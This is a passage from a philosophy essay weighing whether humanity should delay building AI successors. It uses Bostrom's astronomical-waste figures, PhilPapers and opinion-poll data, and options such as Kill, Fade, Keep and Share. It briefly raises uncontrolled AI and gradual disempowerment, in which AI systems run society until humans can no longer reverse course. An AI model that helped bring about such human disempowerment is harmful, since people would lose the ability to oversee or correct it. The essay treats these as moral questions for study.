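A 10% chance of settling the matter may also be too hopeful. Among philosophers who took the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers say this fits the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. But 42% of respondents in 2020 thought philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little, and only 4% none. AI minds that reasoned better than we do might speed up progress, though it would be unwise to rely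 only on them for advice about whether they should replace us.

### The price of a century

For an impartialist, the case against waiting is that the universe's resources are going to waste in the meantime. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates the loss. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10¹³. With advanced technology, he thinks, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would be enough for 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans, the loss would be more than 10 trillion lives a second.

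Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed, even though these figures make any delay seem terrible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades or centuries uses up a tiny fraction of the available time, while a disaster could lose all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

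We can use this to compare a century's delay with a 1% chance of a mistaken extinction. Ten million years is 100,000 centuries, so if a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, the expected loss from the 1% chance is at least 10⁴³. Waiting a century is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than one in ten million. The worked case assumes a much larger loss from delay, as if the future would last only about a million years, but even then the expected loss from the 1% chance is 100 times the loss from waiting a century.

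But Impartial and Constraint disagree about what would count as a mistake. Bostrom is concerned with risks that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. AI minds that flourished after us would also have originated on Earth, so our extinction need not be a disaster in his sense. An impartialist should fear instead that our successors will feel nothing, or will soon die out. The first is more than a remote possibility. Of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question about other minds, only 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it.

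The worked case assumes there is no such doubt. Otherwise, Kill might not rank first under Impartial. Fade loses a hundredth of a point through delay, but it gives people several decades to discover that the successors are not conscious, and then to have children after all and later build better successors. That would save a future worth at least 100 points, so even for someone certain of Impartial, Fade beats Kill if the chance of making the discovery in time is more than one in 10,000.

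Delay looks worse to people who think morality is about benefiting those who exist now or will exist anyway, not about creating extra happy people. Bostrom points out that advanced technology might greatly extend the lives of people alive today, most of whom would die if we waited a century. He thinks that someone with this view has to balance speed against safety. But this is a reason to develop medicine faster, and curing ageing doesn't require replacing humanity.

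An agent who always waits has also, in effect, chosen Keep. This can happen because if waiting a century loses almost nothing now, the same will be true in 2126 and again in 2226. An impartialist can postpone many times, since 100,000 such delays would lose about 1% of the future, but she should stop when another century is no longer likely enough to reveal a mistake.

### When waiting is no protection

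All these calculations assume that the world will stay safe while the agent thinks. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median estimate was a 6% chance of human extinction this century. If AI successors would have survived the disaster, waiting a century to build them carries a 6% chance of losing the future, and an impartialist should not accept that to avoid a 1% chance of a mistake. This is a better argument for haste than the starlight wasted by waiting. But uncontrolled AI is one of the main dangers such experts have in mind, and a society that held back from building successors might face less of it. Share would also provide AI survivors without ending humanity.

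Waiting can fail because other people don't wait. Suppose the agent's own successors have a 1% chance of being a mistake, and a careless rival's have a 10% chance. If she holds back and there is a 50% chance that the rival will go ahead, she has exposed the future to a 5% risk to avoid a 1% risk. Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting is safer only if the rival is less than 10% likely to act. But the people running every AI company can use this argument, including the careless ones. It also doesn't justify going ahead under Constraint, which doesn't permit the agent to kill everyone just because somebody else is about to.

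An agreement to wait together would avoid this problem, and it might be popular. In the Bryson Gillette poll, just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until developers prove it safe. In the poll that Teslo describes, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Yet 67% of the people Bryson Gillette surveyed expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway.

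The option is also worthless if humans lose the power to use it. Teslo worries about what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the influence they now have through their work and their place in institutions. A society could choose Keep, let AI systems run its economy and government for a century, and then find that it could no longer change its decision. The opposite danger is a human government that permanently bans successors and suppresses the arguments for them. Humans would remain in charge, but nobody would be free to act on what they had learned.

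Finally, waiting would not make Kill permissible if Constraint is true. The victims in 2126 would be different people with the same right not to be killed, so an agent who plans to think for a century and then order the killings would only postpone the wrong. She also can't count on becoming less confident in Constraint. If she expected further thought to lower her credence, she should already have lowered it. Time is more likely to change what people want, and everyone alive in 2126 might freely choose Fade.
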